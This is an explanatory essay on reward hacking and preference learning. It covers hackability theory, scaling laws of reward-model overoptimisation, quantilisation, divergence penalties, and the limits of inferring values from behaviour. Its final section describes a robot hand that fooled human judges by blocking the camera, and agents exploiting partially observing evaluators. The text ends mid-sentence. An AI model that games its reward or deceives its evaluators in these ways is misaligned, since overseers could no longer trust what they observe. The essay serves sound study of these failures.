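Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can safely maximise one reward in place of another. Write J₁(π) for the total that policy π can expect under the first reward and J₂(π) for its total under the second. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

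Switching from π to π′ then raises one total and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an agent can never lose true reward by improving its observed reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this reward is unhackable. If she rewards only the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the two rooms are worth more.

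Rounding can cause the same problem. A reward of 1 for every room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic and bedroom than by cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 together.

Even the safe version of the first example fails once the robot can act at random. Take the reward for the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies:

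| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen, every day | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house one day in six, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

*Daily averages, worked out for the example by Skalse and colleagues.*

Switching from the first policy to the second raises observed reward and halves true reward.

This example follows the general proof. Suppose the robot cleans everything with probability λ and nothing otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, true and observed reward both rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest, so every other policy matches one of these mixtures in true reward and one in observed reward. The kitchen policy matches λ = 1/3 in true reward and λ = 0 in observed reward. Any mixture between these, such as λ = 1/6, has more observed reward than the kitchen policy but less true reward. The two rewards avoid such disagreements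 only if each policy matches the same mixture in both, in which case they rank all policies identically.

That argument covers a robot that can roll a die once and stick to the resulting plan. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies, which choose afresh in each situation. Two rewards are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same total. The same holds over only the policies that are close to the best, or close to deterministic. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some unhackable reward with a different ranking always exists.

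The theorem rules out a guarantee against gaming, but it doesn't show that gaming will happen. A robot that fully maximises the attic-and-bedroom reward cleans both rooms, which is a decent result, and it might never adopt the one-day-in-six policy during training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It even counts policies with low observed reward and high true reward, such as solving climate change instead of washing dishes, though we needn't worry if an agent learning to wash dishes never finds them. They cite experiments on how often gaming occurs, in which Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards for nine settings and saw gaming in five.

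They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They advise using such rewards for training in a controlled setting, limiting either the available policies or the optimisation, and checking the resulting policy before deploying it.

### Maximising a reward model

Ibarz and colleagues encountered the problem in 2018 when they trained agents to play Atari games using reward models, which are learned functions that predict human judgements. According to Skalse and colleagues, the 2018 results include many cases of gaming. In some, the learned and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the learned reward kept rising.

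*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect in language models. Developers commonly train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Measuring the true score at every stage would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the OpenAI researchers replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. In this experiment, the gold model's score is the true reward and the smaller model's score is the observed reward.

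Two methods raised the observed reward. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest observed reward. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy is from the original. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each answer, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

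With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d).

The true score starts at zero for the original policy. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means the score starts falling sooner. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The observed score keeps rising throughout. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

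One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers written (n) | Answer with the highest observed reward | Observed reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

*Answers shortened, from Gao and colleagues. The reward model had 12 million parameters.*

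Scores for a single question are much more erratic than the averages the formulas describe. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scores the pothole higher than the sponge. The gold model is a stand-in for human judgement and has errors of its own, and the experiment can't detect cases where both models are wrong in the same way.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could be optimised further before its true score fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

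Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its two scores was about the same. This goes against Everitt and colleagues' prediction that agents better at maximising reward will also exploit its errors more. The evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward could break the pattern.

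### Why the true score falls

Random errors can't easily explain a falling score. Suppose the observed reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If an agent picks answers with a higher observed reward, the share of the increase that is real is, on average,

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of observed reward brings only half a point of true reward, but the agent still gains.

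Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good. That rule works until the language model writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Testing the reward model on more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Imagine a reward model for the tomato garden that has learned from the following situations:

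| Situation | Share of the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants wet | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Plants dry | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| In the bucket | 1% | 0 | 1 |

*Invented figures.*

The reward model is right 99% of the time, and its mean squared error is only 0.01. But an agent that maximises the model's score can go to the bucket and stay there, where the squared error is 1 at every step. A test weights each error by how often the situation occurs in the data, and training the agent changes those frequencies. If the bucket made up one example in 10,000, the reward model would have an even lower test error, and the agent could lose just as much.

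Collecting new comparisons as the agent changes should help, because people then judge the situations the agent now visits. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model in k equal stages would add β × d × log k to the final true score. They assume that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. They didn't test the prediction.

### Later measurements

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but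 over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) asks how the amount of data and the distance from the original policy work together. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

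Ignoring constants, moving further from the original policy helps only while the distance, K, is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons. So to double the useful distance, the designer has to square the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million, which raises performance by about 41%. The formula levels off but never falls, so it can show where the gains stop but not how much an agent loses by going further.

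### Choosing at random among good options

*Quantilisation*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has an agent choose at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the best-scoring one. In its usual form, the agent ranks examples of ordinary behaviour by observed reward and picks one at random from the top fraction.

If that fraction is f, no action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary gardening episodes ends in the bucket. An agent that picks from the best tenth will use the bucket at most 1% of the time. The limit rises to 10% for the best hundredth, and an agent that picks from the best thousandth may use the bucket every time.

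Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to their corrupt-reward decision process, using states instead of examples of behaviour. Their agent visits every state, makes a list of those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. They keep the assumptions of the five-rooms example, including that good states are plentiful. If at most q of N states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret is at most

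1 − (1 − √(q/N))² per step.

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. Under the assumption about good states, at least 32 states reach it. At most one of these is corrupt, so the agent has at least a 31-in-32 chance of choosing a state whose true reward is 0.97 or more. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, while an ordinary maximiser could lose nearly all the available reward.

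Choosing at random helps only because maximising leads an agent to corrupt states more often than chance would. The guarantee also depends on the share of states that are corrupt. With two corrupt rooms out of five, it offers little protection, since the agent could still lose 0.86 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent on their small grid with one corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with less than 0.01 for Q-learning. Its observed reward was about the same. Picking one of the five high-scoring tiles at random would give roughly this result, because four of the five have a true reward of 0.9.

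With a single goal tile, the average true reward ranged from 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.05 at 0.8. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for a grid of this size, but it assumes that good states are plentiful, which they weren't. Results also varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

Other kinds of randomness don't work as well. An agent that usually takes the best-scoring action and sometimes a random one still spends most of its time at the corrupt tile. Choosing at random among high-scoring *policies* can also fail, because hundreds of them may lead to the same bucket. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues designed a general version that draws on policies whose rewards come from different states. It must first estimate the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

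In the CoastRunners boat race, an agent that limited how hard it maximised reward might give up the extra 20% or so that circling earned. It could then choose from a large range of winning policies.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also let the agent maximise its reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from a policy that she trusts. Developers of language models already do this with the KL divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set out when such a penalty can guarantee that the agent won't do worse than the trusted policy. (Laidlaw also led the AssistanceZero experiments in Minecraft.)

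One definition of a reasonable proxy is easier to satisfy than unhackability. People choose a reward because it rises and falls with what they want in the situations they have in mind. The definition therefore counts the observed reward as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over everything a trusted policy does. Reward gaming happens when an agent trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the trusted policy.

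One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human-driven traffic. Higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But an agent that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while drivers on the slip roads wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the usual link between average speed and journey time was no guide to whether blocking the slip roads would help.

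The penalty depends on how often each policy visits each situation. If a situation takes up a share m of the new policy's time and a share b of the trusted policy's, the *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = average of (m/b) over the new policy's time − 1.

The main theorem states that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [observed gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are per step and relative to the trusted policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of true and observed reward under that policy. If the expression in square brackets is above zero, the true reward must have gone up.

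The garden figures from the previous table show how this works. Suppose they describe how a trusted gardener spends its time. Its true reward averages 0.5 and r is about 0.98. Two policies now get the maximum observed reward of 1 at every step:

| Policy | χ² | Observed gain / σ′ | Penalty | True gain guaranteed | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plants wet | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | at least 0.40 | 0.50 |
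| Stay in the bucket | 99 | 0.98 | 1.97 | at least −0.51 | −0.50 |

*Worked out from the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues.*

The observed reward doesn't distinguish the two policies, but the penalty does, because the trusted gardener often has wet plants and is rarely in the bucket. So the designer doesn't have to list the bucket as a fault.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for two changes to the usual penalty for language models, which compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation. One is to compare how often the policies reach each situation, because small differences in actions can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted policy's actions while the patient's blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone can't guarantee an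 improvement in general.

The other change is to replace the KL divergence with χ², because χ² grows much faster as the agent enters unfamiliar situations. For the policy that stays in the bucket, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the trusted gardener spent only one step in 10,000 there, the KL divergence would double to 9.2, while χ² would rise to 9,999.

Nobody can calculate these shares directly in a large environment. The team's algorithm trains a classifier to tell the two policies' visits apart, much as adversarial imitation does, and uses its output to estimate the penalty. They tested it in five environments, including the tomato garden, with a sprinkler in the role of the bucket. True rewards were as follows:

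| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | – |

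*Medians of five runs from Laidlaw and colleagues, with the best version of each penalty. Higher is better.*

Every agent trained without a penalty did worse than the trusted policy, but with a penalty on visits, every agent in the first four environments did better than it. The gardener with this penalty beat the gardener trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best policy.

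For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL runs varied. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and visits to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a real designer can't see. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. The χ² penalty on visits did well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a rough guess is less risky. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*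 (2026) builds on the same definition but uses robust optimisation, which means planning for the worst case.

### What restraint costs

The drawback is that an agent kept close to a mediocre policy tends to stay mediocre. The penalised agent achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the blood-glucose simulator, but only 21% in pandemic control. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy with higher observed and true reward exists, but the gain they can guarantee is not above zero for any policy.

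The guarantee doesn't cover any policy that enters a situation the trusted policy never visits. An agent that stays within the guarantee can't use a real sprinkler that nobody has used before, just as a cautious robot using inverse reward design would avoid one. Laidlaw and colleagues reply that the designer at least avoids doing worse than the trusted policy, and that the new policy will be nearly optimal if the trusted one is. That is a good argument for improving an existing system in small steps, but it's less attractive to someone who wants a machine to find solutions people have missed.

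Another objection is that the penalty may only stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true score at any given distance from the original policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, with a larger gap between observed and true score than without the penalty. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful, as the chatbot results suggest, but the designer has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the observed reward whether the true score has passed its peak.

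Distance from the original policy is also an imperfect measure of how hard an agent has searched. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, and that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially.

The method also depends on the trusted policy being trustworthy. Suppose the designer takes it from a gardener that already spends 98% of its time in the bucket, with wet plants 1% of the time and dry plants 1%. χ² is now 0.02 for an agent that stays in the bucket and 99 for one that keeps the plants wet, so the penalty pushes the agent towards the bucket. The correlation between the rewards would also have dropped to about 0.01. A designer who could measure this would see that something was wrong, but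 measuring it requires an independent check on which plants are wet.

Quantilisation has the same weakness, because nearly all of the highest-scoring tenth of such a gardener's episodes would involve the bucket. A designer can reduce the risk by starting from recordings of people whose work she has inspected, but this depends on whether those people did the job well and whether her inspection covered what they did off camera.

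## Does behaviour show what people want in situations they never met?

The value learner in the garden example did well because its owner had already faced the same choice. She could have used the bucket but watered the plants instead, which raised the probability of W, the hypothesis that she values watered plants, to about 95%. Most gardeners have never had such a bucket. If she hadn't had one either, the robot could have watched her for years and learned nothing about what to do when it found one.

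### A garden with no bucket

Suppose the owner can only water the plants or rest. Watering is worth 3 and resting is worth 0, both under W and under L, the hypothesis that she values plants that *look* watered. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model then gives her the same probability of watering under either hypothesis:

e³ / (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95.

If the odds start even, they are still even after 1,000 mornings, because each time the robot sees her water, it multiplies them by 0.95/0.95 = 1. The robot then starts work in a garden that does have a bucket. At even odds it values the bucket at 3.5 and watering at 3, so it goes to the bucket.

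The robot learned from the 1,000 mornings that she prefers watering to resting. Its belief about the bucket, however, comes entirely from its prior. If the designer had started W at more than 60%, the robot would have watered the plants, but only because of the designer's opinion.

A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why. For a single decision with β = 1, it reduces to

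reward of an action = log(probability that she takes it) + any constant.

The owner waters about 95.3% of the time and rests 4.7% of the time. The logarithms are −0.05 and −3.05, so watering is worth 3 more than resting, whatever the constant. Her choices show the differences in value between the options she had. The formula gives no value for an option she never had, because her behaviour provides no probability to put into it.

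*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version. Even if we know exactly how a person behaves in one environment, two kinds of change to her reward would be consistent with that behaviour. One is potential shaping, the adjustment that would have fixed the boat race. The other is any change to the reward in situations that she reaches with probability zero, such as the alcove for an owner whose garden doesn't have one.

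### Which ambiguities are harmless

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but it doesn't help choose between W and L in the bucket example, because watering beats resting by 3 under both in the owner's garden.

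Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* adds the change in an assigned value from one state to the next.
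- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If digging turns up a potato half the time, a reward of 2 for a potato and 0 for nothing is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way.

These changes are harmless only while the environment stays the same. An outcome with probability 0 contributes nothing to the average, so redistribution can give it any reward. In the owner's garden, a wall stands where the alcove would be, so stepping towards it never leads into an alcove. In the robot's garden, the same step always leads into the alcove, so the robot's behaviour depends on a reward that made no difference in the owner's garden.

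Potential shaping can cause trouble too. Suppose the robot has learned a reward for each action in each place, including a penalty of 10 for walking north from the porch to the tap and a reward of 10 for walking back. In the owner's garden, the two cancel out. The robot's garden has a second door where the owner's has a wall, so the robot can also reach the tap by walking east from the porch, which carries no penalty. It can go in by the new door, come out by the old one, and gain 10 each time, much as the boat did with its three targets.

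Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard models of human choice, optimizing a reward learned from a person's behaviour can produce the wrong policy once the rules of the environment change, even if the model describes the person perfectly. Changing only the starting place does not cause this problem.

In practice, inferred rewards often transfer well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes an assessment that inferring rewards has had "great success" in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar settings. But a new street consists mostly of lanes and junctions like those drivers have already dealt with. The designer can also watch the same person in several environments. The same paper cites a 2022 proof that enough variety in the environments' rules guarantees transfer, even if the reward isn't completely identified.

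For the garden, that variety would have to include a bucket, or something the robot treats like one. Suppose the owner has a spray that makes dry leaves shine and she never uses it. This is evidence against L if the robot assumes she would feel the same about the spray and the bucket. The designer made that assumption by grouping both under "plants that look watered", and her behaviour doesn't show that it is true.

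*Efficient Reward Identification* also considers preferring rewards with few non-zero entries. If the robot keeps a separate number for every place, this preference sets the alcove to 0 and the robot waters the plants. If it describes rewards by features instead, W and L tie again because each uses one feature ("is wet" for W and "looks wet" for L).

### What she wants and how she errs

So the designer might give the owner a bucket and see what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this isn't enough to tell what she wants. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is her *planner*, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all her skill, habits and mistakes. A pair explains her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows, and for every possible reward there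 is some planner that makes this true.

Suppose the owner has a bucket and waters the plants anyway. One explanation is W with good judgement. Another, which we can call H, is that she values how the plants look but waters out of habit and never thinks of the bucket. Assume that H predicts watering as reliably as W does, and start W, L and H at one third each. After one morning of watering, W and H each have a probability of about 49% and L has less than 3%. The bucket is worth 1 under W and 6 under both H and L, so for the robot it is worth about

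0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 6 ≈ 3.6,

which is more than 3. Further mornings eliminate L but leave W and H tied, with the bucket at 3.5. The robot therefore uses a bucket that it has watched its owner ignore 1,000 times.

Watching the human in more environments doesn't help in general. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what she would do in every state, so it has nothing left to observe.

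### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations might favour W in this small case, because H needs an extra clause about habit. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same preference would also favour some absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

| What she values | How she chooses |
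|---|---|
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she values |
| Doing exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not doing what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what she really values | She gets everything backwards, compared with how she really plans |

*Explanations from Armstrong and Mindermann, in words.*

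Each of these explanations predicts her behaviour perfectly. The first three are only slightly longer than a description of that behaviour. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behaviour.

The explanation of a person's behaviour that we would accept is probably longer than an absurd one, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as an error has to include the exact size of the error for each product. If that makes it 100 bits longer than an absurd explanation, a standard simplicity prior makes it about 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

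Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Their result about the last row is firmer. Any explanation (p, R) can be turned into (−p, −R) by adding two minus signs, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The programs have almost the same length, so simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite. A robot that considers both equally likely values every action at

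0.5 × R + 0.5 × (−R) = 0

and has no reason to do anything. This is the mirror-world argument from the No Free Lunch theorem, with the owner's judgement in place of the faulty sensor, and it leads to the same bound of half the worst possible regret.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that gives the right explanation a one-letter name. The result applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, are short. This restriction seems fair, because inventing the special language would require knowing the right explanation already. Simplicity still fails to identify the right explanation when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

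The stronger objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that they do, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions define what counts as sensible behaviour.

Their poker example shows how easily we overlook such assumptions. Alice has a full house, and only four tens could beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens.

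We might be able to tell whether Alice was judging by the cards or by Bob if we looked inside her decision process and knew what its parts stood for. In ordinary life, we would instead watch what she did when she already knew his hand. That works only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The Boltzmann model with a positive β is a normative assumption. It excludes the backwards owner, who would need a negative β, and it excludes H, because a person who really preferred the bucket would usually take it. If the owner has a bucket and ignores it, the robot can again conclude that W is probably right.

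According to Skalse and Abate, a robot that only needs to find the best policy can use the Boltzmann model even if the person's choices don't follow its formula, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. If the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. The assumption that people choose perfectly allows no error of any kind.

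These results assume unlimited data, where a wrong β only scales the inferred reward up or down. After a single observation, β still affects how much the robot should update its beliefs, as in the original bucket calculation.

People can fail to meet even the generous condition. To this robot, an owner who wants healthy plants but gives in and uses the bucket on most hot days looks like someone who values appearances on hot days.

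None of the standard models is robust to a wrong *discount rate*, which is how much less a person values a reward for each week she has to wait. Suppose the owner values a ripe tomato at 1 and a better variety at 2, but the better one won't be ripe for ten weeks. She discounts by 10% a week, so waiting is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 to her and she tends to take the ripe one. The robot assumes she discounts by only 1% a week. It infers from her choices that waiting is worth 0.70 to her, and calculates that the better variety is worth 0.70 / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.77 when ripe. Because this is less than 1, the robot brings her the worse tomato even when both are ripe.

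This 2022 result counts any change in the best policy as a failure, however small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error. It removes the harmless differences between two rewards, scales both to the same length and takes half the distance between them. This gives 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. Plain distance would be misleading because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Using the new measure, the paper concludes that very mild errors in the model of human choice can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

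This can happen when choices are nearly random. Suppose an owner with β = 0.1 waters on 51% of occasions and weeds on 49%. The robot infers that watering is worth 0.4 more. If a sore back that isn't in the model shifts these figures to 49% and 51%, the robot infers that weeding is worth 0.4 more, an error of 1 on the scale. The same shift would barely matter with an attentive owner.

The robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such mistakes catastrophic in some cases. Suppose the robot thinks its owner could have turned on a sprinkler, when she had none. It considers two hypotheses: she likes wet plants however they get wet (watering by hand 3, sprinkler 6), or she likes the work itself (watering by hand 3, sprinkler 1). These are the numbers from the original bucket example, so after one morning of hand watering,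 the robot is 95% sure that she wouldn't want a sprinkler. The garden then goes without a useful sprinkler because of the same inference that protected it from the bucket.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Besides their behaviour, people give evidence of what they want when they compare options, correct mistakes, write reward functions or say it directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out a common framework for learning a reward from many such sources. If the sources are independent, the robot combines them by multiplying the odds from each one.

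Whether this helps in the garden depends on what the sources are about. Watching the owner water doesn't change the odds of W over L. Neither does a reward function that she tested in a garden without an alcove, or a comparison between two ordinary gardening videos, so a robot with all three sources still goes to the bucket.

Suppose she mentions that she is growing the tomatoes to eat. If she is four times as likely to say this under W, then the probability of W rises to 80%, the bucket's average falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and the robot waters the plants. The robot learns more about what she wants from this one remark than from 1,000 mornings of watering. Weaker evidence would also have changed its decision, as long as it was more than 1.5 times as likely under W.

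But her remark is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. The robot has to assume that she generally means what she says and knows what she wants. This is a mild assumption when she is talking about tomatoes, but a stronger one when she is talking about choices where people deceive themselves.

### Asking about the bucket before using it

The robot can ask people for feedback rather than wait for them to offer it. Reddy and colleagues (2020) proposed having people evaluate hypothetical behaviour, so that an agent can learn about a situation before anyone has been in it. This is a form of decoupled feedback, because the robot can ask about the alcove while it is among the tomatoes.

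Suppose the robot asks, "Would you be happy if every plant looked wet from the alcove but was really dry?" The owner has a 90% chance of saying no under W and a 20% chance under L. If W and L start out equally likely, the chance of a no is 55%, and the robot then waters the plants and expects a reward of 3. After a yes, which has a 45% chance, the bucket is worth about 5.4. On average the robot expects 4.1 if it asks and 3.5 if it doesn't, so it should ask unless the penalty for asking is more than 0.6.

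The wording of the question matters. If the robot shows her a picture taken from the alcove and asks whether she likes it, she sees wet plants and says yes under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing from her answer. To ask a useful question, the robot needs a model of the world in which plants can look wet but be dry, and it has to tell her whether they are wet or dry.

The robot also has to pick this question out of a huge number of possible ones. It can use the calculation above to choose, since a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. It will find the bucket question if it has thought of both W and L, but it has no reason to ask if it has never separated being wet from looking wet.

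### Caution needs a reference point

When the robot can't ask, it can choose the option that does best in the worst case, as in inverse reward design. In the garden, that means watering the plants. But the choice can depend on where each reward has its zero, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix.

| Hypothesis | Watering | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 |
| L | 3 | 6 |
| L, with 4 subtracted from everything | −1 | 2 |

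*The garden figures, with one harmless change.*

The last two rows predict the same behaviour, because subtracting 4 from every option doesn't change the differences between the options. But if a cautious robot compares W with the last row, the worst case is −1 for watering and 1 for the bucket, so it chooses the bucket. A change that doesn't affect a robot considering one reward can therefore affect a robot comparing several.

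Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every reward relative to a fixed reference, such as the starting state, the average outcome in the training world for which the designer wrote her reward, or the other routes available. When the starting state is set to zero, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. If the gardener starts out resting and resting counts as 0, subtracting it changes nothing, and the gardener waters the plants. If it starts out in the alcove, the bucket counts as 0 under both hypotheses, while watering is worth 2 under W and −3 under L, so the cautious gardener keeps the bucket on its head.

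## Can the agent change or hide the evidence it learns from?

An agent that learns from people acts in the same world as they do, so it can affect what they see before they judge it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved between the objects and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judge as if it was grasping them.

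The robot was trained on a reward model learned from human comparisons, as language models are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person picks the better of two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and keeps comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour as it trains. This method can teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to write a reward for. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

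Christiano and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This accounts for occasional errors, but not for a camera angle that misleads the person every time. They also found that collecting comparisons throughout training stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works only if the person can recognise the exploit, and someone fooled by the robot hand's trick would have kept approving of it in later comparisons.

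OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. But it added them only after somebody had noticed that the view was misleading. Decoupled feedback, such as a later inspection from the side, could also have exposed the trick.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns from a judge like this. Let G be the true total reward of a run, and let G_obs be the total the judge expects, given what she saw and what she believes about the rest. She tends to prefer the run with the higher G_obs. If the designer assumes she sees everything, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, and the agent maximises G_obs.

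She overestimates a run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). The paper compares the agent's policy with the truly best policy and defines two failures:

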